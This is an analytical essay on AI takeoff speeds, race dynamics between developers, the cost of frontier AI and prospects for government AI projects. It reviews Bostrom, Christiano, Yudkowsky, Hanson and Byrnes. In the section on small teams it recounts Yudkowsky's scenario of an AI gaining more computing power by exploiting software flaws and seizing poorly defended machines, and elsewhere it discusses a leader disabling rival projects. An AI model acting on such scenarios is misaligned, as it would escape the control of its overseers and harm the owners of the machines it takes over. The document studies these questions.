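To estimate the lag, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both regarded as strategically important.

| Technology | First country | Second country | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 36 |
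| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

Bostrom concluded that lags of a few months to a few years are typical. But of the six cases, three had lags of four months or less and three had lags of three years or more. Some of the figures also depend on what counts as catching up. The Soviet Union tested a bomb with some fusion reactions in 1953, but most of the bomb's power came from other sources, so his 36-month lag must be measured to the 1955 test. Counting the earlier bomb would cut the lag to about a year.

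The estimate has held up, even though six weapons and space projects are a small and rather odd sample from which to forecast software. Most lags measured since 2023 fall within his range, but those between the American leaders are near the bottom of it or slightly below. He had thought that globalisation and better surveillance might shorten lags. But he expected them to stop shrinking at some point, because a rival that had chosen a worse approach could need many months to switch even if it watched the leader closely.

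He also expected few serious competitors, noting in an endnote that any one technological goal usually has no more than a handful. His example was graphics chips, with two main firms and a third at the cheaper end. If there were a vast number of projects, the top two would probably finish close together, but he doubted that many could afford to compete. The three companies competing for the lead in December 2026 roughly match the number he expected.

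### A six-month lead and a two-month lead

In Bostrom's example, takeoff lasts one year and the leader starts six months before the next project. Each project takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover, then three more to reach superintelligence. The table shows months since the leader's start and adds a version with a two-month lead, which is close to the typical gap between the leading American developers.

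| Event | Six-month lead | Two-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Follower reaches human level | Month 6 | Month 2 |
| Leader reaches the crossover | Month 9 | Month 9 |
| Follower reaches the crossover | Month 15 | Month 11 |
| Leader reaches superintelligence | Month 12 | Month 12 |
| Follower reaches superintelligence | Month 18 | Month 14 |

If each project takes three months to go from the crossover to superintelligence, a leader with a six-month lead has superintelligence three months before the follower reaches the crossover. Bostrom thought this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, which it could make permanent by disabling the other projects. With a two-month lead, the follower passes the crossover a month before the leader reaches superintelligence, and reaches superintelligence two months after the leader.

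The general rule takes a line of algebra. Call the lead *L*, the time from human level to the crossover *C*, and the time from the crossover to superintelligence *S*. The leader finishes at *C* + *S*, and the follower reaches the crossover at *L* + *C*. The leader therefore finishes first only if

*C* + *S* < *L* + *C*, or simply *S* < *L*

The length of the climb to the crossover, *C*, doesn't matter if it is the same for both projects, whether that is nine months or nine years. Only the length of the last stage matters, so even a takeoff that lasts for many years could have a single winner if its last stage were shorter than the lead.

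The rule assumes that the follower neither copies the leader nor gets held up by it. It also leaves open what happens when the lead is too short. Bostrom's illustration with falling recalcitrance suggests that a short lead can still turn into a large gap. Before the crossover, when capability doubles every 18 months, a project two months ahead is only about 8% more capable. By the time the leader has grown a thousandfold since the crossover, a follower two months behind has grown about twelvefold since its own crossover, so the leader is some 80 times as capable. The leader took nearly 18 months to get that far, so a two-month lead is far too short to satisfy the rule. The growth curve is almost vertical at this point, so the exact ratio means little, but a follower can evidently still fall far behind after passing the crossover.

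### A race with a single winner

A race between many developers can still have a single winner, though people sometimes treat the two scenarios as opposites. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published a year before Bostrom's book, combined them in a mathematical model of how much safety several competing teams would sacrifice to build the first AI. The paper assumed that this AI would be so powerful that only the first one would matter.

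Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A large *μ* means that capability matters much more than skipping precautions. If *μ* is 1, the weakest possible team can match a fully cautious team of the highest capability by dropping every precaution, but if *μ* is 6, it can make up only a sixth of the difference. The last parameter is enmity, *e*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, so when *e* is 1, it minds losing as much as a disaster.

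Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway, where *n* is the number of teams. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

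*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, going from two teams to four halves everybody's level of safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With enmity at 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, *μ* = 1 | Five teams, *μ* = 1 | Two teams, *μ* = 6 | Five teams, *μ* = 6 |
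|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 8% | 19% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger, except in the middle row when skill matters a lot. There, each team knows only its own capability and takes risks if it knows it is weak, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. The paper's more surprising result is that teams are safest when they know least. A leader has more reason to drop precautions when it can see a rival close behind than when it can't see its rivals.

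The model isn't evidence that real races end with one winner, because Armstrong and colleagues assumed a single winner. But the model is just as consistent with five teams or fifty, so the number of developers competing in 2026 doesn't refute the prediction that one of them would end up in control. It does count against stories like Tegmark's, in which the winner never had a rival.

### Christiano's case for gradual progress

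*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) was the most influential reply. It argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. Very powerful AI should therefore come before incredibly powerful AI, and should already be transforming the economy and the military balance when the more powerful AI arrives. A project that took the lead would then face many competitors with systems nearly as good.

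Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later argued about the essay online, with Yudkowsky going through it passage by passage. One passage he quoted applies the idea to money. If somebody can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth raising half that sum to train one that could merely transform the world, and collecting six months of enormous profits. Investors who understand this will keep moving earlier, so by the time AI gets close to human level, the field should be too crowded and well funded for any team to leap ahead just by being the first to spend seriously.

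Christiano applied the same reasoning to self-improvement, arguing that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. He expected AI to overtake human researchers when it works about as fast as they do, so progress just after that point should be fairly similar to progress just before. He estimated that AI systems would then take about a year, rather than weeks, to become twice as useful. Later doublings could come faster, perhaps in six months and then three.

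These numbers are close to Bostrom's. In his illustration of falling recalcitrance, growth at the crossover is only twice as fast as before, and the first doubling takes 7.5 months. A takeoff that Christiano calls slow could easily count as moderate in Bostrom's scheme, where one project might or might not pull far ahead. The dispute about a single winner is therefore about how close the followers are and how much they can copy, as well as about speed.

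As a guest contributor to Grace's reading group in 2014, Christiano had separately argued that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with a lead still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. He estimated that a team with a $1 billion budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everybody else. It would then be equivalent to a team with $10 trillion, which he noted was still only a modest fraction of the world's output. He expected small groups to sell or lease a new technology instead of hoarding it, because it earns more when more people use it.

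The size argument has weakened as budgets have grown. A developer that spends $100 billion needs only a hundredfold jump to reach the same $10 trillion. Christiano also conceded that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, particularly if they took the world by surprise. If research capacity suddenly became the resource that mattered most, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%.

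Yudkowsky thought the whole approach relied on the mistaken intuition that a design with 95% of the ingredients should have a good part of the effect. He asked which earlier cryptocurrency had nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions. His best example is a nuclear pile, the earliest kind of reactor. Each generation of neutrons produces the next, and their number grows if the multiplication factor is above one and shrinks if it is below one. After 10,000 generations, a factor of 0.999 leaves about one neutron in 22,000, while a factor of 1.001 turns each neutron into about 22,000. The two piles are almost identical, but only the second sustains a chain reaction. Yudkowsky said there may well be a mediocre self-improving AI before the great one, but it might come only a month or even an hour earlier.

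He also pointed to chimpanzees and humans, who have similar brains but very different effects on the world. Christiano's answer, as Astral Codex Ten explains it, is that evolution was not selecting for the ability to develop technology, so it left easy improvements unmade for a long time. Companies that want useful AI have good reason to make such improvements as soon as they can. That seems a good reason not to rely heavily on the chimpanzee comparison. AI research might still have a threshold like the nuclear pile's, and Christiano himself put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

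*Most Technologies Aren't Races*, another essay on the same blog, makes a similar distinction. When the United States developed the atomic bomb, its enemies had nothing comparable, but when it developed stealth bombers, they had planes that were a bit easier to detect. On this view, being two years behind in AI normally means having somewhat worse AI, and the winner of a race takes everything only if AI improves itself explosively beyond some threshold.

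### What the evidence so far can test

Christiano's prediction about AI spending has held up well. In the 2021 exchange he guessed that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and development, and he expected something more like trillions before the most dramatic changes. Yudkowsky replied that such a world sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. The biggest data-centre owners were on course to spend $770 billion in 2026, which is much closer to the world Christiano described, although the comparison is loose because much of that money pays for buildings and chips rather than research.

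Developers have also built and sold weaker versions first. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all earn money from models that they replace within months, and none of them waited for a system powerful enough to take over the world. GPT-4 was a large, sudden jump, but no later model has led on general tests for nearly as long. This supports Christiano's view of the period before the crossover. Yudkowsky could reasonably answer that his strongest claims concern what happens afterwards, and that a nuclear pile with a multiplication factor of 0.99, just short of a self-sustaining reaction, also looks unremarkable.

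Two of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance look weaker than they did in 2014. Developers now train their models on enormous amounts of internet text, so a system that reaches human level will already have done most of the reading that he imagined it doing in a few weeks. The leading systems also need huge data centres, and a million dollars can't buy a thousand times as much of that hardware. Bostrom listed the possibility of such hardware needs among his reasons for not ruling out a slow takeoff. But a developer with enough chips to train a model can also run a great many copies of it, as Magma does in Cotra's scenario, so some of the hardware advantage remains.

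Bostrom's argument depends most on the time from the crossover to superintelligence, which nobody has measured because no AI system is known to have passed the crossover. His three months were just an example. If the real figure is a few days, even the 16 days between Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 would have let the leader reach superintelligence before its rival reached the crossover. If it is two years, no lead since 2023 would have been long enough.

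## Could a small team have built advanced AI alone?

No small team has built a frontier model on its own, and the cost of trying keeps rising. Anthropic now spends about as much on computing every four days as it did in all of 2023. Bostrom's argument about lead times holds for a project of any size, but Yudkowsky went further and thought a few clever people with modest hardware could win. His view was a poor guide to how AI developed up to 2026, though it could still prove right if somebody finds a far cheaper way to build AI than the leading developers use.

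### Yudkowsky's case for insight over hardware

In posts he exchanged with Hanson in late 2008, Yudkowsky argued that software matters much more than hardware. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees can't do the work of one person. He thought that, similarly, a thousand scientists who talk to one another can't match a single mind that has read everything they have read and can connect it directly.

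Yudkowsky also suspected that the hardware already existed. A neuron fires about a hundred times a second, while an ordinary processor in 2008 ran two billion cycles a second. The brain makes up for its slowness by doing a vast number of things at once, but he guessed that much of this was just looking up stored answers. He roughly estimated that a mind about as smart as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even one from 1996. He thought about ten big insights were still missing, and possibly only one or two.

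A small team could find ten insights, and Yudkowsky belonged to one that intended to. In 2006 his employer, the non-profit Singularity Institute, was asking for donations on its website to build a self-improving AI.

He thought that whoever built advanced AI first would keep the gains, because AI systems could not easily share improvements. At the AI conferences he attended, hardly any two systems shared a design, so an improvement to one was useless to the rest. Even two systems with the same design might store the idea of an apple differently when each first saw one, and then neither could read what the other had stored. He expected sharing to get harder as systems became more sophisticated.

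A team that started small could also get more hardware later. Yudkowsky imagined an AI running on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to complete its next round of improvements. It could rent more computing power, or search for flaws in the software that runs the internet and take over badly defended machines. Even if ten thousand times the computing power made it only ten times faster, every later improvement would run on the bigger system.

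The break-in part of this scenario looks more plausible than it did in 2008. Mantell and Stewart report a controlled test in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by working backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users. A few people in a basement could afford that, although they would be using a model that a large developer had built.

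### Hanson's case for a crowd

Hanson began by imagining a company called UberTool. It tells investors that it will improve a set of tools, use the better tools to improve them again, and keep everything to itself until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He asked what evidence would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real case Hanson knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people make better tools. Six years later his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext. Few teams have been so far ahead, and this one was working on the right problem, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights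 as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of makers and users.

He also listed conditions that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead. Unequal resources and designs that depend on a few crucial choices widen the gap, while leaks, shared standards and firms' need for one another's parts narrow it. Yudkowsky accepted every item and added some of his own, including "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. They largely agreed about which conditions mattered but disagreed about what AI would be like.

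Hanson expected AI designs to converge. New technologies often start out in many forms, as cars did when some ran on steam, before people settle on what works. He thought the variety Yudkowsky saw at conferences was a sign of an immature field, and that commercial developers would try much harder than visionaries to match standards and share code. Once most systems looked alike, a good idea for one would help them all. He expected their power to come mainly from large stores of knowledge and computing power, and only a little from clever new designs.

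### Scoring the debate

In 2023 the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn went through the collected debate, about 700 pages, and scored the predictions that could be tested by then. 1a3orn scored them by asking which debater's readers would have been more surprised by what happened. Using a single document made cherry-picking harder, and 1a3orn mostly counted predictions that appeared more than once.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | 1a3orn's verdict |
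|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky, clearly |
| Will AI come before computer copies of human brains? | Probably | Slightly more likely not | Yudkowsky, weakly |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Does an improvement to one system help others? | Rarely | Yes | Hanson |
| Does progress need a great deal of computing power? | No | Yes | Hanson |
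| Does AI need the knowledge people have built up? | Not much | Yes | Unclear |
| Will progress come from a few big insights? | Yes | No, from many small ones | Depends on the reading |

Overall 1a3orn put Hanson a little ahead, but thought that different weights could turn this into a tie or a large win for him.

Yudkowsky was most clearly right about Cyc. Hanson admired it and expected serious AI developers to import its facts, but none of the leading language models needed them. By 2011, Hanson had already acknowledged that Cyc might hold the wrong knowledge or store it in the wrong format.

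Whether advanced AI needs human knowledge is a harder question. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play the board game Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky took this as support for his view. Hanson answered that he had always allowed for fast progress by narrow tools. Language models are evidence against Yudkowsky's view, since developers train them on a large share of everything people have written. 1a3orn also cited two later game-playing systems, for StarCraft II and Dota 2, as needing human data to get started, but the Dota example is wrong because OpenAI's system learned from scratch by playing against itself.

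Several readers disagreed with the verdict on sharing. They pointed out that developers mostly retrain their models instead of reusing old ones, and that averaging the weights of two language models works only if both began from the same starting point and shared their early training. Yudkowsky has a decent case on the narrow question of whether developers can transfer knowledge between finished models. But a small team's chances depend more on whether its rivals can use its ideas, and he was wrong about that. Nearly all leading models now use versions of one design, the transformer, so an improvement to it can help almost every developer.

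Another reader challenged the verdict on computing power by imagining that somebody had sent the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer back to 2008, but no modern chips. The reader thought people would have made a lot of progress quickly. They would have got further than they did, but computing power would have held them back. The fastest supercomputer of 2008 performed about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that speed, training GPT-3 would have taken ten years, and training DeepSeek V4 Pro about three hundred.

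Some readers also thought Hanson was judged too leniently. He expected AI to need a lot of separate engineering for different skills, so a single simple design that learned to write, translate and program should have surprised him as well. One reader complained that the predictions were too vague if people still argue about who won after seeing the results.

Yudkowsky set himself one fairly clear test in December 2008. He described programmers who only partly understood what they were doing and who pushed an AI smoothly up to average human ability, perhaps using huge amounts of hardware. He said this would count as "a hit against me to some degree", because it seemed unlikely. This scenario is close to what happened. He also predicted that such an AI would not keep improving smoothly past the cleverest people without an intelligence explosion. That prediction is still open, since the models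 of 2026 beat experts at some things and fail at ordinary office work.

### What it costs to compete

Anthropic's accounts are the best evidence of what a new developer has to spend, because the company started in 2021 with no other business to fund it. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You) gives the figures for 2023 and 2026, and *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* (Nolan, 2026) gives those for 2024 and 2025.

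| Period | Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $433 million |
| 2024 | About $2.4 billion |
| 2025 | $7.33 billion |
| July to September 2026 | Nearly $10 billion |

The latest figure is almost $40 billion a year, about 90 times the 2023 level. Spending has grown about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Mantell and Stewart estimate that the AI computing capacity added worldwide each year is growing about 2.5-fold annually, so the two companies are probably taking a growing share of it.

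Much of this money pays for running models for customers, so the table is a poor guide to the cost of training one model. In March 2024, Claude 3 Opus matched GPT-4, the year-old leader, after a year in which Anthropic had spent less than half a billion dollars on computing. Catching up at that time already cost far more than a few friends could afford, but a well-connected start-up could raise the money.

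Anthropic also needed less of its investors' money than these sums suggest, and customers have paid for much of its growth. Most of its reported $42 billion loss for 2025 was a $34 billion accounting charge (Dina, 2026, *We must pay Google the difference*), and its operating loss was about $8 billion. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it.

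But they pay for models at or near the frontier, and a developer that wants to stay there has to order computing power years ahead. The leaked prospectus listed $518 billion of future commitments, most of which Anthropic can't cancel. Mowshowitz puts the total at roughly $800 billion, based on the version Anthropic filed in October.

A small team can buy more AI performance with the same money each year. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, faster than the cost of electricity, batteries or DNA sequencing ever fell. But the team's competitors can also buy last year's abilities cheaply.

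Staff numbers are harder to compare, but the credits on technical papers give some idea. Google's 2023 paper on its PaLM 2 model lists 18 people for the training data, fewer for the design of the model, and more than 18 for the computing infrastructure. This fits Hanson's picture of many small contributions better than it fits a picture of ten insights.

### DeepSeek and the famous founders

DeepSeek, a hedge fund offshoot, looks like the best exception. Its December 2024 report on DeepSeek-V3 put the cost of the training run at about $5.6 million. A month later it released DeepSeek-R1, which *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) credits with surpassing OpenAI's o1.

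The $5.6 million, however, covered only one training run at rental prices and left out the earlier research and experiments. The hedge fund had already built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia chips, and the V3 report lists about 200 contributors. Benaich was also marking one of his own predictions as correct. On Epoch AI's index, R1 scored below o1.

DeepSeek showed that a medium-sized company with unusual skill could come close to the leading developers while spending far less. But it reached a level of capability that OpenAI had already shown to be possible, whereas the small team in Yudkowsky's scenario was supposed to build advanced AI first.

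Well-known researchers have also started very small companies. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had about ten employees at Safe Superintelligence when it raised $1 billion in September 2024. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, raised about $2 billion for Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. Investors gave these small teams so much money mainly because of what the founders had done at a large developer.

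Keen Technologies, founded by the games programmer John Carmack, is closer to the older scenarios because it spends little on computing. But 1a3orn noted that even a firm like this buys machines that would have outperformed any supercomputer of 2008, at least at the low-precision arithmetic AI uses.

Anthropic may be the most successful small team so far. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) mentions seven co-founders, and five years after they started, their company shares the lead. But they didn't do it alone. Nolan reports that Amazon and Google invested billions and supply much of the computing power. Google is also one of Anthropic's two main rivals.

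Small groups have done better at finding ideas. Three people in Toronto built AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the current AI boom in 2012, and trained it in under a week on two gaming graphics cards. Eight people wrote the transformer paper. Yudkowsky was right that a handful of researchers can change the field with one insight. But both groups published their work, and much larger organisations then spent the money to find out how far the ideas could be developed.

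### A cheaper method that nobody has found

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, published a long defence of the small-team scenario in 2025. He accepts that language models need enormous data centres, but he thinks they are the wrong kind of AI and that a method closer to the human brain's will replace them, probably in 5 to 25 years.

Byrnes's main evidence is the brain. The cortex, its folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and he thinks they all use more or less the same learning method. Some 25,000 genes have to specify the brain along with the rest of the body. And people invented farming, computers and rockets with the same brain that evolved on the savannah. He concludes that a fairly simple and very powerful way of learning exists, and that nobody yet knows how it works.

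Byrnes guesses that training such an AI would take less than a thousandth of the computing power that language models needed in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so by that guess the AI would need less than 2 × 10²². Ten of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at their full speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second each, could perform that many in 23 days. Training Grok 4 took 25,000 times as many operations.

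He also expects the method to look useless until very late. Language models became useful early because they imitate human writing, whereas an AI that works things out for itself has to learn a great deal before it can do anything a language model can't. He thinks that once it first looks impressive, another 0 to 30 person-years of research would take it far beyond human ability. That could take two years, or no time at all if a single training run passed both points. *AI 2027* expects language models to lead the way and puts the research needed for the same progress at millions of person-years.

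One good objection from readers is that the brain has about 100 trillion connections, and if each takes one byte of memory, storing them would require about 3,000 of the best gaming graphics cards. Byrnes thinks one card might be enough. Nobody knows how much memory a connection corresponds to, so the objection casts doubt on his estimate without disproving it.

It also seems odd that nobody has found the method already, given how cheap it would be to test. One reader estimated that buying as much computing as a human brain does in a lifetime, perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations, cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 by 2030. Thousands of laboratories can afford that. Byrnes replied that valuable ideas sometimes go unnoticed for years, and gave wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin as examples. He could have added that the price fell this low only recently. The same reader thought cheap computing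 was a reason to take a new method seriously, but not enough on its own to put the chance of one within ten years above about 25%.

Byrnes's other example was the Riemann hypothesis, then a famous unsolved math problem with a $1 million prize. An AI-assisted proof settled it in November 2026. The case shows that an important idea can stay hidden for well over a century, but it also suggests that existing AI can help find such ideas. The companies with the best AI would then have a good chance of discovering the new method themselves. Byrnes expects language models to remain research tools, like search engines. In an interview in early 2026, he conceded that their abilities would probably have surprised him, but he still thought they couldn't keep building new concepts on top of one another for years, as people do.

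Other readers doubted that the next method would be so different. The cortex may do roughly what a transformer does, while other parts of the brain supply what transformers lack. In that case the next kind of AI would be a language model with some additions, and the existing leaders would start well ahead. Several alternatives to the transformer match it without clearly beating it, which might mean most of the gains come from scale. It might also mean all these designs share the same flaw, as Byrnes would expect.

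A small team that found a cheap method might still not end up in charge. Byrnes himself expects that tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such an AI once they knew how. A large developer that learned the method could run it on far more chips than the inventors had. If the last stage took a week, the inventors could win before anybody else noticed, but if it took two years, they would have to keep their method secret throughout, and techniques usually spread between companies within months. The history of AI since 2008 is weak evidence about which is more likely, because every frontier model so far has come from the expensive family of methods that Byrnes expects to be replaced.

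## Why has no government project taken the lead?

A congressional commission and a cabinet secretary have called for the United States to build advanced AI the way it built the atomic bomb. Yet as of December 2026, no government is known to run a leading AI project. The main reason is probably that investors and customers were paying for frontier models before any government offered to. A government therefore has little to gain from taking over a developer when it can hire or pressure one instead.

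### What Bostrom and Aschenbrenner expected

Bostrom thought in 2014 that governments would probably try to nationalise any project on their territory that they believed was close to takeoff. If the project was abroad, a powerful state might steal it, bribe or kidnap its staff, or destroy it. He expected intelligence agencies to start watching AI research once prestigious scientists widely believed that superintelligence might be close. The agencies could then track the leading project fairly easily by concentrating on the few with the most funding.

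Bostrom also saw ways governments could miss the approach of advanced AI. A breakthrough might come without warning, or officials might find the subject too disreputable to take seriously. Politicians might not act even on a correct warning. The physicist Leo Szilard needed Einstein's signature to get President Roosevelt's attention, and Roosevelt still doubted the bomb when the project was at full scale. Carrigan (2023), in *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, thought Bostrom expected too much of governments.

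The American government has noticed the race to build advanced AI. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). Bostrom's forecast applied only to projects that governments believed were close to takeoff. There is no public sign that any government believes this of any project yet, so the forecast remains largely untested.

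In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028 in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, his long essay on the future of AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly human-level ability at most tasks.) In his account, the leading companies more or less voluntarily merge, Congress provides trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site. He thought a start-up could never stop Chinese spies from copying its models, and that Washington would not let a chief executive command the most powerful weapon in the world. He also thought a national project with a clear lead could pause for safety work, which competing companies could not. He expected China to mount an all-out effort too, building power stations faster than the United States and stealing the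 algorithms.

Aschenbrenner's deadline is still up to two years away. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (May 2026), Dubach found that most of the essay's predictions about technology and infrastructure had come true or looked on course, while most of the political ones had not. No companies had merged, Congress had not provided the trillions, and export controls had loosened. Aschenbrenner had also expected a frightening demonstration, perhaps of AI hacking, to push Washington into action. Claude Mythos Preview arguably provided one in April 2026, but no government takeover followed.

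That isn't much evidence against him, because his own precedent, the Manhattan Project, also started slowly. Einstein's letter reached Roosevelt in 1939. The physicist Enrico Fermi then waited months for $6,000 of research money, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941, more than two years after the letter. The commission made its recommendation about two years ago.

### How AI differs from the atomic bomb

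Comparing AI to the Manhattan Project assumes that the government is the only buyer, the technology has no civilian market, the work can stay secret, and the materials are scarce enough to control. The last assumption fits AI fairly well, but the first three fit it badly.

Only a government would have paid for an atomic bomb in 1942, but a government that wants advanced AI has to compete with companies that already have the money. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that pooling computing power in one organisation would bring the growth of training runs forward by about a year, even without much other help. That is much longer than the typical two-month gap between the leading American developers, so a national project could plausibly take the lead. A full national project could reach training runs of 3 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027 instead of the end of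 the decade, while spending a smaller share of national output each year than NASA did during the Apollo programme. But even NASA's peak share, about 0.7% of American output in 1966, would today be a little over $200 billion a year, less than a third of what the biggest data-centre owners are spending.

Aschenbrenner answered the objection about civilian products by pointing out that nuclear technology also had peaceful uses, and that Boeing built long-range bombers with the military before it used the same technology for the 707 airliner. In both cases, however, the military version came first, whereas AI developers started by selling chatbots and programming tools. A government that reserved the best models for itself would take them away from paying customers and would have to replace the lost income.

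Even the atomic bomb project of the 1940s could not keep all its work secret. Los Alamos, the town that housed the bomb's designers, did not appear on maps, and families arrived there under code names, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*. The Soviet Union still tested a bomb four years after the United States, with help from spies. AI developers have been far more open. They published many of the methods they depend on, including the transformer, and a researcher who knows the unpublished ones can resign and join a competitor. Aschenbrenner considered poor security a sufficient reason by itself for a government project. But poor security also makes a project that starts late less useful, since nobody can take back a method that competitors already know.

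The comparison with the Manhattan Project works best for the supply of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) explain in *How to Catch a GPU* that TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, only three firms make the memory that AI chips need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. But the Manhattan Project built its own plants to enrich uranium, while an American AI project would depend on factories in Taiwan or on chips that companies have already bought.

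### What governments have done so far

Every leading developer in the United States and China is a company. The American companies get their money from shareholders, customers and other technology companies. The Chinese state is financially linked to Z.ai through city-owned funds, but Z.ai competes with the other Chinese leaders, so the state has not combined their work into one project. Such a project might not put China in the lead. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that attribute about 1.1 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to China, or less than 6%.

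The American programme that looks most like a state project is the Genesis Mission. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes it as a national effort to build the world's most powerful scientific platform. Its chief, Darío Gil, talks of an "Internet of Science", according to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. The programme mostly uses AI for research, and it produced 297 projects in its first year, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). Several agencies contribute to the $5 billion programme, according to Washenko (2026), in *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*. Anthropic spends the same amount on computing in about a month and a half.

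Genesis also relies on the companies that a Manhattan Project would replace. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to Genesis in October. Genesis was far from receiving trillions of dollars in new money, and Gil was rejecting reports that his office was diverting other research funds to it.

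The most serious attempt at control came in a contract dispute. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms for using its models. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reports that officials threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, and to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The combination was odd, because commandeering a leading developer implies that the military can't do without its models, while calling it a supply-chain risk implies that the military shouldn't buy them. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, found the law ambiguous and thought its application depended on exactly what the government demanded. According to jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the dispute ended with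 the Pentagon designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

Talk of government ownership came next. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that President Trump said in June that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, days after Senator Bernie Sanders had made a similar case. In July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) described a proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for leading AI companies to give 5% of their shares to American public funds. Neither idea appears to have led to a public stake in these companies. On 30 October, Ackerman was still calling for a government takeover in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*.

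### What would count as nationalisation

People use "nationalisation" for anything from a small government shareholding to outright seizure. A workable definition is that a government nationalises a developer if it owns enough of the company to choose the management, or if it takes the legal power to decide which models the company trains and who may use them.

A government can take control of AI development without buying the companies that do it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) explains that the Defense Production Act lets the US president compel companies to accept defence contracts and control the distribution of essential supplies. The government might in effect ban frontier training outside its own project by claiming the necessary chips, while leaving the companies in private hands.

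| Event or proposal | Who chooses the management | Who decides what to train | Nationalisation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | Private owners | The companies | No |
| Forcing a company to supply an existing model | Private owners | The company | No |
| Declaring a company a supply-chain risk | Private owners | The company | No |
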